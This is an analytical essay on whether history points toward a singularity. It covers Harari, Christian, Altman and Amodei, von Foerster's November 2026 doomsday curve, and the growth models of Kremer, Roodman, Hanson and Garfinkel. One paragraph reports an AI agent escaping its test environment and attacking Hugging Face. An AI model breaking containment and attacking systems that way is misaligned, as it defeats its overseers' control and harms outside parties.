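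In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari focuses on whom people obey. People once looked to gods for authority and now look to human feelings, in elections, markets and love affairs. He suggests that they may come to trust algorithms that know them better than they know themselves. Such algorithms would need intelligence but not consciousness, and he thinks the two are already separating. Humans could lose the lead by always taking a machine's advice, without any machine seizing control. A small upgraded elite might remain important while most people become economically useless. Harari presents these as possibilities, not prophecies, and hopes that describing them will help people choose something else.

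David Christian's big history is an exception among these accounts. His eras begin at thresholds of complexity, where the right ingredients meet the right conditions and something new appears. There are eight so far: the Big Bang, stars, new chemical elements, planets, life, humans, farming and the modern world of fossil fuels. He thinks humans are distinguished by "collective learning", the ability to share knowledge precisely enough for it to build up over generations. In *Origin Story* (2018) he considers a sustainable world order as a ninth threshold, with a question mark. Christian covers much the same past as Kurzweil, at the same scale, but reaches a different conclusion, which suggests that we can't infer the next era from the sequence alone.

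| Version | What defines an era | What superintelligence changes | Do humans stay the main actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | How much power people control | Absent; human minds must grow | Yes, in a new form |
| Kurzweil | What holds information | Merges with people and speeds up their inventing | Yes, if enhanced people count |
| Bostrom | Pace of growth, in the opening only | Who controls the future | Not by default |
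| Karnofsky | Pace of science and technology | Provides researchers that can be copied | Perhaps not after this century |
| Tegmark | What life can redesign about itself | Opens hardware to redesign | Depends on the outcome |
| Harari | Whom people obey | Moves authority from feelings to data | Possibly a small elite |
| Christian | Level of complexity | Not a threshold of its own | Yes |

### One more step, or a different kind of step?

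Farming, writing and steam changed both what people could do and how they invented. Towns brought inventors together, writing preserved their results, and laboratories eventually made invention a paid job, but the inventors were still people. In most versions of this history that include superintelligence, the inventor is no longer necessarily a person after the next transition, and it's not obvious that such a change belongs on the same list.

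Whether there is a precedent for superintelligence taking over invention from humans depends partly on how far back the history goes. In Kurzweil's account, a species that made technology took the lead from natural selection, and Tegmark's Life 2.0 begins at almost the same moment. A history of life on Earth therefore includes one earlier change of inventor, or a few if brains and DNA each count. The growth figures include none, because every estimate of world output covers a period when humans did the inventing.

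Industry offers a precedent for a participant dropping out while output keeps rising. American farms had over 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors had taken over their work. The precedent is worrying but not close, because horses supplied power and had no part in deciding what to build.

If superintelligence is the next in a series of eras, past intervals and growth rates might help predict when it will come and how large its effect will be, but only if the process behind them continues after people stop running it. If it is a break from the series, it makes sense to say that humans will lose the lead, but past intervals are then a poor guide to the date. A forecaster who takes the date from the series and the consequences from the break needs to explain why the pattern survives the change.

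Karnofsky comes closest to an explanation. In his account, growth works the same way before and after superintelligence, because more minds produce more ideas, and only the supply of minds changes. Superintelligence would then drive growth as minds always have, but would still be a break with the past for the people involved. This holds only if machines can do the whole of a human researcher's job, including the experiments and whatever else slows research down. We can't settle this from the historical record, because it contains no such machines.

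### The story as company leaders tell it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out the sequence most plainly in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, in which technology takes humanity from the Stone Age to farming, then industry, then an age of intelligence. As quoted in thezvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point when AI begins to improve itself. The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, identified the loop behind the forecast, in which AI improves research, the research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

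This argument adds factories to Good's. But Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, uses history mainly to reassure. "If history is any guide", he writes, people will find new things to do and new things to want, as they did when jobs changed after the industrial revolution. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. The comparison is weak because displaced farm workers moved into work that machines could not yet do. Altman also argues that people care about other people and not very much about machines. This is a fair reason for optimism about nurses and musicians, but it applies much less to human researchers, since few people mind who discovered their medicine.

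Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead uses growing up as his comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, quotes his warning that AI will "test who we are as a species", and UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes his phrase "rite of passage". Growing up happens only once, so the comparison provides no series of earlier cases to extrapolate from. Amodei's sense of timing comes from inside the industry. In a passage quoted by Lockwood, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.

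Amodei also discusses the move off the farms, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson from Altman's. He thinks people recovered from earlier shocks because each new machine replaced only a narrow range of human abilities, so they could turn to work that used others, whereas AI may quickly replace most of those abilities at once. The two agree on what happened to the farm workers but disagree about how much AI will leave for people to do. Both men run companies that are trying to build what they describe, which is a reason for caution about both essays.

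By July 2026 Altman had moved the date to the present, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk posted much the same in response to recent AI advances, including an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task humans had given it and that OpenAI could shut it down. He wanted to see an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

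Jackson's test is who makes the decisions, and Vinge's is whether greater-than-human minds exist and have taken over invention. A break-in is poor evidence that either test has been met. Altman's gradual version has no comparable test, and as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, so his predictions can be proved wrong.

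## Has growth been speeding up toward a fixed date?

World population growth sped up toward a fixed date for roughly three centuries. In 1960 a group at the University of Illinois fitted a curve that ran to infinity in November 2026. The actual population kept pace with the curve until the 1990s, then fell behind because families across the world were having fewer children. The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. World output is harder to judge. A similar curve fits the long-run estimates and runs to infinity around 2047, but much of that fit comes from the same growth in population.

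### An equation for people who cooperate

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, began with animal populations. A population grows by its births minus its deaths, so if each animal's chances of breeding and dying stay the same, growth is exponential. Usually, though, crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so growth per head falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off along an S-curve.

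The three authors thought people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate mostly compete with one another, whereas people form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean better protection from hunger and disease, and so faster growth per head. They wrote this as

growth rate = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

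where *N* is the population and *a* and *k* are constants to be found from the data. If *k* is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Any positive *k* gives hyperbolic growth, with the solution

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *K* is another constant, and *t*₀ is the date when the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The paper calls this date "doomsday".

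To find the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, dropping any they suspected of copying another. Their best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

and the estimates typically missed it by about 7%. Roodman finds it unclear how they managed this in the age of the slide rule. He thinks they probably settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the formula to it.

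Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The table repeats the calculation for later years, next to rounded UN figures.

| Start of year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
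|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 0.87 | 205 | 8.3 |

### Friday the thirteenth

The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That is mid-November 2026, when von Foerster's birthday, 13 November, falls on a Friday. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), the New York Times reported at the time that he had picked a suitable day within the range.

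It is less clear how far von Foerster was joking. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found that he and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then settled on the funnier line that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never explained the joke. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke too. But the article also seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

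One of the demographers' objections to the paper, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that the population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The formula breaks that limit about eighteen months before doomsday, but its growth rates become implausible well before then. It gives a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Even if nobody died, 14% growth in a year would require more than half of all women of childbearing age to give birth that year.

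Harold Dorn, another critic, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but demonstrating it took about thirty years. The economist Javier Birchenall points out, in an essay covered by Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), that conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, and the hyperbolic curve did better. In 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The world had passed 5 billion people by then, compared with the formula's 4.7 billion.

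Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the real population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it fell behind from about 1993. The difference is too small to matter because counts of the world's population are rough.

The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts its peak at about 2.3% a year in 1963, a rate the formula does not reach until the mid-1980s. The population was growing faster than the formula required in 1963, and the lead it built up kept it ahead for three decades while its growth slowed. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the forecast was doing well, although the growth rate had peaked a generation earlier.

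The formula gave an infinite world population for the day itself. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the UN estimates about 8.3 billion for that year and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### What the Vienna conference made of it

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a conference on 12 and 13 November 2026 to mark the date. Its announcement, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, listed sessions on the mathematics of singularities, on doomsdays in religion and popular culture, and on "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". The institute also asked participants to consider a "looming population peak", which is nearly the opposite of what von Foerster warned about.

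*Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that many of those present laughed at the old forecast but argued seriously about whether such warnings do any good. Some pointed out that alarm about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to curb pollution, and that the models behind pandemic lockdowns helped prevent the deaths they forecast. Others worried that a frightening forecast can advertise the thing it warns against. They feared this was already happening with AI, because the companies' warnings also make their products sound powerful.

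Luke Kemp, an existential-risk researcher affiliated with Cambridge, said he lost sleep over AI's power to worsen existing problems such as mass surveillance and inequality. His research suggests that societies rarely collapse from a single cause. Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026), relaying the Austrian broadcaster ORF, reports that the organiser Stefan Thurner described the doomsday wording as a way to draw attention to the real problem of fast population growth. Participants at the Vienna meeting also discussed ageing and the burden on pensions.

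The warning in von Foerster's paper probably did little to lower birth rates, which fell in rich and poor countries alike, among people who had never heard of it. People did cite the paper, including in a document in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, which used it to argue that the government had no compelling reason to want more people.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group assumed that a larger population grows faster but said little about how. Several economists have proposed explanations. Roodman credits Simon Kuznets, also in 1960, with the observation that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. In a 1993 paper, Michael Kremer adapted Ronald Lee's 1988 model to turn this idea into a feedback loop between population and technology, then tested it statistically against long-run population estimates.

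The loop begins with Thomas Malthus's view of farming societies. When somebody invents a better plough, the land yields more food, more children survive, and the population rises until people are about as poor as before. Technology therefore determines population size. In the simplest version, 1% better technology supports 1% more people.

People in turn determine how fast technology improves. Suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by the same small percentage. Ideas differ from land or tools in that any number of people can use one at once, so a discovery helps a population of a billion as much as it helps a village. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

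growth of technology = *g* × *N*

where *g* measures how inventive each person is. Since population follows technology, its growth rate is also *g* × *N*. That is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1, almost exactly the value he found.

Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on the shape of a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. As the theory predicts, Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is suggestive at best, because there are only five cases and the regions also differed in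 climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The loop can also stall for a long time. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, assembled 206 estimates of world population and found that it stayed near 200 million for more than five hundred years around the time of the Roman Empire. There were far more potential inventors then than at the dawn of farming, yet the number of people the world supported grew almost not at all for centuries. Kremer's equation describes a tendency over thousands of years, so the stall does not refute it, but the equation is a poor guide to any particular century.

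### How falling fertility broke the loop

The loop continues only if extra output leads to extra people. This stopped happening in the twentieth century with the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. A society can gain from this only once. If half of all children die before they can become parents, saving all of them doubles the number of parents in the next generation. After that, growth can speed up further only if families have more children.

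People chose to have fewer children. Pielke attributes this to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to towns, and IBTimes UK adds easier access to contraception and more paid work for women. Families became smaller as countries grew richer, whereas Malthus had expected prosperity to bring more children. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly the cut von Foerster asked for. Families made this cut without any central control, so in Ediev's view humanity had a built-in "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for regulating population, that was missing from the model.

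Lee's model had already included something like this, with more people still producing better technology but better technology slowing population growth. So falling fertility does not necessarily count against the idea that more people produce better technology. Ediev himself thinks the formula's long success may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge, but one that could not keep population growth accelerating indefinitely.

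Birchenall thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook a temporary pattern for a permanent law. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the first farming age, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall applies the same warning to people who now fear depopulation. As a parody, he extends Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and announces that the planet will be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would still leave almost two million people.) He also applies the warning to AI, where current progress may be real and important without being bound to accelerate forever.

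This seems right about the population curve, but it doesn't settle what happens to invention, because only part of the loop has broken. People still have ideas that raise output, but the added output now goes mostly into higher incomes rather than population growth. More schooling can increase the number of researchers for a while even if the population stops growing. After that, the extra researchers would have to come from something other than births, and Karnofsky's answer is AI.

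### A date that moves

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) re-examines the curve with sixty more years of data. Yakovenko, a physicist who also organised the Vienna conference, plots one divided by the population against time. On this graph, hyperbolic growth is a straight line sloping down, and the singularity is the date when the line would reach zero.

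He finds a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, pointing to 2030. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, tripling in about three thousand years. From 3000 BCE growth sped up gently, along a curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. Had that curve continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Around 1700 growth became about four times as fast.

Von Foerster's group boasted that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. By Yakovenko's figures, the best forecast available to Elizabeth was off by more than a thousand years. The two fits use different curves and different guesses about early populations, which evidently can move the predicted date by a millennium. For the year 1, von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people and Roodman's series gives 168 million, a difference well within the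 margin of error for that date.

Even with better data, the date remains uncertain, because a larger exponent can compensate for a later date. Yakovenko describes an earlier study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 using singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But his two curves cross in 1693, well before steam power mattered much anywhere, and any two quantities that rise for three hundred years will tend to correlate, whatever the cause. Still, the change itself does not depend on his method. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, who work with growth rates rather than totals, also find that the 1960 equation fits about 290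 years of the industrial era. They place the end of the fit some six decades ago, while Yakovenko places it after 2000. The difference makes sense if the total stayed ahead of the equation's prediction for a generation after the growth rate began to fall.

For the future, Yakovenko borrows a device from quantum physics that lets a line approach zero, bend and turn away. Applied to his graph, it turns the singularity into a peak:

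*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

With *C* at 263 billion, the population tops out in 2030 at 8.23 billion.

That peak already looks too low. The UN's estimate for 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko warns that he fitted his formula to World Bank counts, which run slightly below the UN's. But the World Bank counted 8.062 billion people in 2023, and the world adds around 70 million a year, so the World Bank's count should have passed 8.23 billion by about the end of 2025. Annual growth is a better test than total population, since a peak in 2030 requires growth to be nearly over by now. His formula predicts an increase of only about 30 million people in 2026, less than half the real number.

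The curve after 2030 is even harder to believe. Because the formula is symmetrical, the population would fall as quickly as it rose, to about 5.8 billion in 2062, when the UN expects it to be still rising. The UN's demographers work from the ages of people already alive and the number of children they are likely to have, and Yakovenko's equation includes neither. He may be right that the UN's peak is too late, because fertility has been falling quickly, but the curve's symmetry is a weak reason to think so.

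### The same curve for the whole economy

Roodman's paper, dated June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, applies the idea to gross world product. He presents it as an outside view, a forecast from the statistics of past cases that ignores the details of the present one. On the inside view, which considers those details, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and income per head in leading economies has grown at a steady pace for two centuries.

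At the centre of his model is the relation

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is gross world product and *s* is a constant. *B* says how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* were exactly zero, growth would be exponential, and if it were negative, growth would slow as the economy got bigger. From estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy ten times as large would then grow about three and a half times as fast.

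A positive *B* makes every doubling quicker than the last. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 1/1.46, about 0.68, of the time. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.2

times as long as the first (using the unrounded ratio). Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the 19 years of that doubling began such a sequence, the next would take 13 years and the one after that about 9, and output would be infinite by 2060.

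Roodman's model also includes random shocks that push growth up or down at every moment. An epidemic, for example, might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates for the explosion, with a median of 2047. The shocks could in principle prevent an explosion altogether, but he puts the probability of that at about 10⁻⁶⁹.

That last number assumes the equation is right. Someone who sees even a one in a hundred chance that growth has stopped depending on size in this way, and that no explosion will follow, should put the probability of no explosion at one in a hundred or more, however small the equation's estimate is.

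Roodman reports that most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model represented chance correctly, only about a fifth of them would fall in that range. The history in his data is smoother than the model's random shocks would have made it, which may be partly because some of the early figures rest on smooth assumptions.

In the model, growth depends on the size of the economy, so the forecast starts from the economy's size in 2019 and ignores how fast it was actually growing. On a smooth curve of this kind, the number of years left until the economy becomes infinite is 1 divided by (*B* × the growth rate). An explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, implies growth of about 6.5% a year at the start. Actual growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000, so the economy was already growing more slowly than the curve implied when the forecast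 began. The curve puts growth near 9% by 2026, but actual growth has been closer to 3% in most recent years.

Roodman thinks the prediction of infinite output is informative even though it cannot come true, and that economists have been too comfortable with steady growth. Their standard models produce steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed, unexplained rate. When he lets every input grow out of reinvested output, steady growth essentially never happens. Doubling the workers and the machines roughly doubles output, and better technology raises it further, so growth tends to feed on itself. He argues that growth can explode even with falling returns to research, if the other inputs grow fast enough.

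American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at an average of about 1.7% a year. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks steady growth is natural, because economists have suggested that it depends on steady population growth. Roodman concludes that the last two hundred years could be a temporary departure from the long acceleration, though they could equally be the beginning of a slowdown.

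He offers two interpretations of the infinity. Output may still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, before something stops it. Or the economy may destroy something it needs, such as its natural resources, and collapse. Both fit his broader conclusion that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

That conclusion is more believable than the date, but it rests on less independent evidence than a 12,000-year series suggests. Roodman's early income estimates mostly follow population by assumption, so for most of its length his output curve is von Foerster's population curve expressed in dollars. Kremer's loop can explain that stretch, but the loop stopped working in the 1960s. For output to return to the curve, some other input would have to grow as output grows, the way population once did.

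## Did growth rise smoothly or in a few jumps?

Roodman's equation treats the last 12,000 years as one long acceleration. He writes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" on his graph of world output. The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with fairly quick changes of speed between them. The data for the period before about 1500 are too poor to decide between the two descriptions. People have used both to forecast much faster growth this century, but these forecasts are less certain than the descriptions themselves.

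### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes, to 54 estimates of world output between two million BCE and 2000. He revised the paper until December 2000, and the May 2000 revision sets out the fits in detail.

Hanson used Bradford DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE onwards. For earlier dates, he replaced Deevey's figures with two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people in two million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. Those two points cover more than 99% of the period. The earlier one comes from genetic evidence, which is a risky basis for estimating how many people were alive. A commenter on Garfinkel's review of the growth data warned that geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which can fall while the real population rises, for example when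 one tribe wipes out another and spreads over its land.

The simplest way to combine the modes is to add them up. For example, suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every thousand years, and a new one of size 1 inside it doubles every ten years. After 50 years the new economy is only 3% of the total. After about a century the two are equal, and thirty years later the new one makes up nearly 90%. Each part has grown at a constant rate, but the growth rate of the total has risen from less than 0.1% a year to more than 6%.

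Hanson needed four exponential terms to match the data. By his measure, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. The better fit is not surprising, because four exponentials have eight adjustable constants and a curve like von Foerster's has three. One of the four terms, which doubles every 58 years and becomes dominant in 1730, doesn't correspond to anything Hanson could name. It seems to be needed because the economy sped up more gradually than a sum of farming and industry would allow.

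He therefore tried another formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination:

total = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. If *a* is 1, the total is their sum. If *a* is large, the total is close to the bigger mode, and the new mode takes over abruptly. Hanson interprets the modes in this case as substitutes, where people do one instead of the other. If *a* is between 0 and 1, the modes are complements that help each other, and the transition is slow. The total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*, and these weights shift slowly when *a* is small.

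The best-fitting value of *a* for the move from hunting to farming was 2.4, which makes sense because hunters and farmers want the same land. For the move to industry, it was 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better tools for farms. At that value, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with about 40 years in a plain sum with the same growth rates.

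| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the CES version, although it has as many constants as the sum and reduces the total squared error by only 8.5%. It shortens industry's estimated doubling time from 15 years to 6.3. In this version, the world economy of 2000 was still in the middle of the transition, and its fastest growth was yet to come. The old mode would still have been as large as the new one in 2020, when farming was a few per cent of world output, so Hanson had to count much of the non-farm economy as "old". He tentatively suggested that the modes might really differ in how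 knowledge spreads. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the world economy grew nearly that fast.

We can now check the preferred fit against two more decades of data. It implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to about 5.5% by 2020. Measured growth averaged about 3.7% after 2000 and has recently been nearer 3%. Some of that gap arises because DeLong's series adjusts growth upward for new kinds of goods, but the adjustment doesn't explain why growth slowed when the fit implies it should have sped up.

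### Projecting the next mode

Hanson's projection assumes that the next change of mode will resemble earlier ones. Farming doubled output every 909 years and industry doubles it every 6.3, so growth became about 144 times faster. Another speed-up of that size would reduce the doubling time to 2.3 weeks. The larger speed-up between hunting and farming would reduce it to 1.3 weeks. Hanson's third estimate starts before humans, when the brains of the largest-brained animals doubled in size about every 34 million years. The speed-up from there to hunting gives 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

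He estimated when the next mode would begin by counting how many times output had doubled under each earlier mode before another took over. It doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry, so by this rule the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, about 16, the date is 2072. Counting only the doublings of each mode's own term while that term was the largest gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The plain sum of exponentials gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

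The sum also gives a much wider range of speeds. If the next speed-up matched one of its four past speed-ups, a 15-year doubling time would fall to about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The one-year and four-year figures come from the unnamed 58-year mode, which split the move to industry into two smaller steps.

Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to data up to 1900 and projecting the twentieth century. Output in his series grew 37-fold over that century. The sum version predicted 35-fold growth and the CES version 22-fold, mostly because the CES version dated industry's takeover to about 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, so Hanson concluded that these fits estimate growth rates better than transition dates. That seems fair, but the surprisingly precise forecast of one to two weeks comes from the CES version, which did worse on his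 test.

Hanson's forecast changed considerably over two and a half years. On 1 June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used a different model, based on the supply and demand for investment, and put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson told a mailing list that a faster mode might begin within 50 years or so, with a doubling time "between one month and four years". By March 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) expected a doubling time measured in weeks, which Hanson called "a fantastic and radical prediction" in April. The abstract of his final version has "days, not years". The history of the world economy hardly changed over this period, and most of the change in the forecast came from how Hanson fitted that history.

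Industry's doubling time has the most influence on the forecast because the calculation uses it twice, as the starting point and as part of the last speed-up. Using 15 years instead of 6.3 changes the predicted doubling time from 2.3 weeks to about three months. Hanson gave both figures in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, reporting an observed doubling time of about 15 years and a "real" one of about six that the economy was slowly approaching. If the economy never reaches the six-year rate, the two-week forecast no longer holds.

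### What two jumps can tell us

The bigger weakness is that there have been only two jumps in output to generalise from. Brain growth is a third only if a trend in animal anatomy counts as an earlier version of an economy, and Hanson admits that the two are not directly comparable. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". He still argues in another post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, that we would be crazy to ignore whatever patterns exist at the largest scale. It is reasonable to notice these patterns, but harder to see why two cases should let us predict a third to within a week.

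The fit also doesn't explain what the next mode would be. Hanson suggests looking for something small that is already growing at the new speed, as scientific journals were in 1750. His best candidate was computer hardware, which was then doubling every one to two years, 26 to 52 times too slow for a two-week doubling time. The lack of a faster candidate is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a sector that doubled every two weeks would go from a billionth of the economy to equal the rest of it in about fourteen months, so it could easily be too small to notice today. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

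Roodman objects on more theoretical grounds that if the modes are exponentials that have been growing all along, farming and industry must both have existed two million years ago, in amounts too small to measure. With a 6.3-year doubling time, industry would have doubled more than 300,000 times since then, so its starting size would have been a decimal point followed by some 95,000 zeros, and no one believes such an economy existed. The formula describes output as a function of the date but doesn't explain why one state of the world leads to the next.

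Hanson's partial answer is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Economists have since built models of this kind. In *From Neolithic Revolution to industrialization*, a society takes up farming only once its population passes a threshold, and industry requires passing another. Population can stop growing before it reaches the first threshold, and then people remain hunter-gatherers permanently. Such models explain how growth could jump, but they remove the reason to expect jumps at predictable times.

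### Garfinkel's case against a smooth curve

Contrary to Roodman, Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues against the claim that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. Everyone in this debate accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, so the disagreement depends on the earlier data.

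Garfinkel fitted population figures up to 1700 with an equation like Roodman's, in which the growth rate depends on population raised to some power. The fit put that power between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, but extends almost to Roodman's 0.55, so it doesn't show whether the growth rate was trending upward before industrialization. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because so many of the population figures are guesses.

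Garfinkel had more hope for radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists can date charcoal, seeds and bones from a region and count how many belong to each century, assuming that more people leave more remains. These counts don't depend on the atlas of McEvedy and Jones. They often show growth surging within a particular millennium, which the archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming in that region. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's review, because it suggests that the agricultural revolution was a set of separate regional accelerations. Adding the regions together would smooth these out, so a gradual rise in the world total could hide many local jumps. Hanson's single farming mode would then be an average of many different regional histories.

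Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the review with Garfinkel, didn't trust the radiocarbon counts because people who settle down and start making different things may leave more remains per person, which would look like a population boom. He also couldn't find any fixed event marking the start of "intensive" farming. Many of the regions had farmed earlier, and the start date seemed to have been set at whatever point the count began to climb. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, and gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence on the question.

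His sympathy for jumps comes more from economic history. If more people produce more ideas, as in Kremer's loop, it's odd that the industrial revolution began in Britain. China was about as advanced and had something like thirty times as many people, but historians usually think it made negligible technical progress in the same period. Chinese growth in the sixteen centuries before 1800 seems to have come largely from new crops, drained marshes, terraced hills and wider markets, and less from better machines. Scale doesn't explain modern cases very well either. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history.

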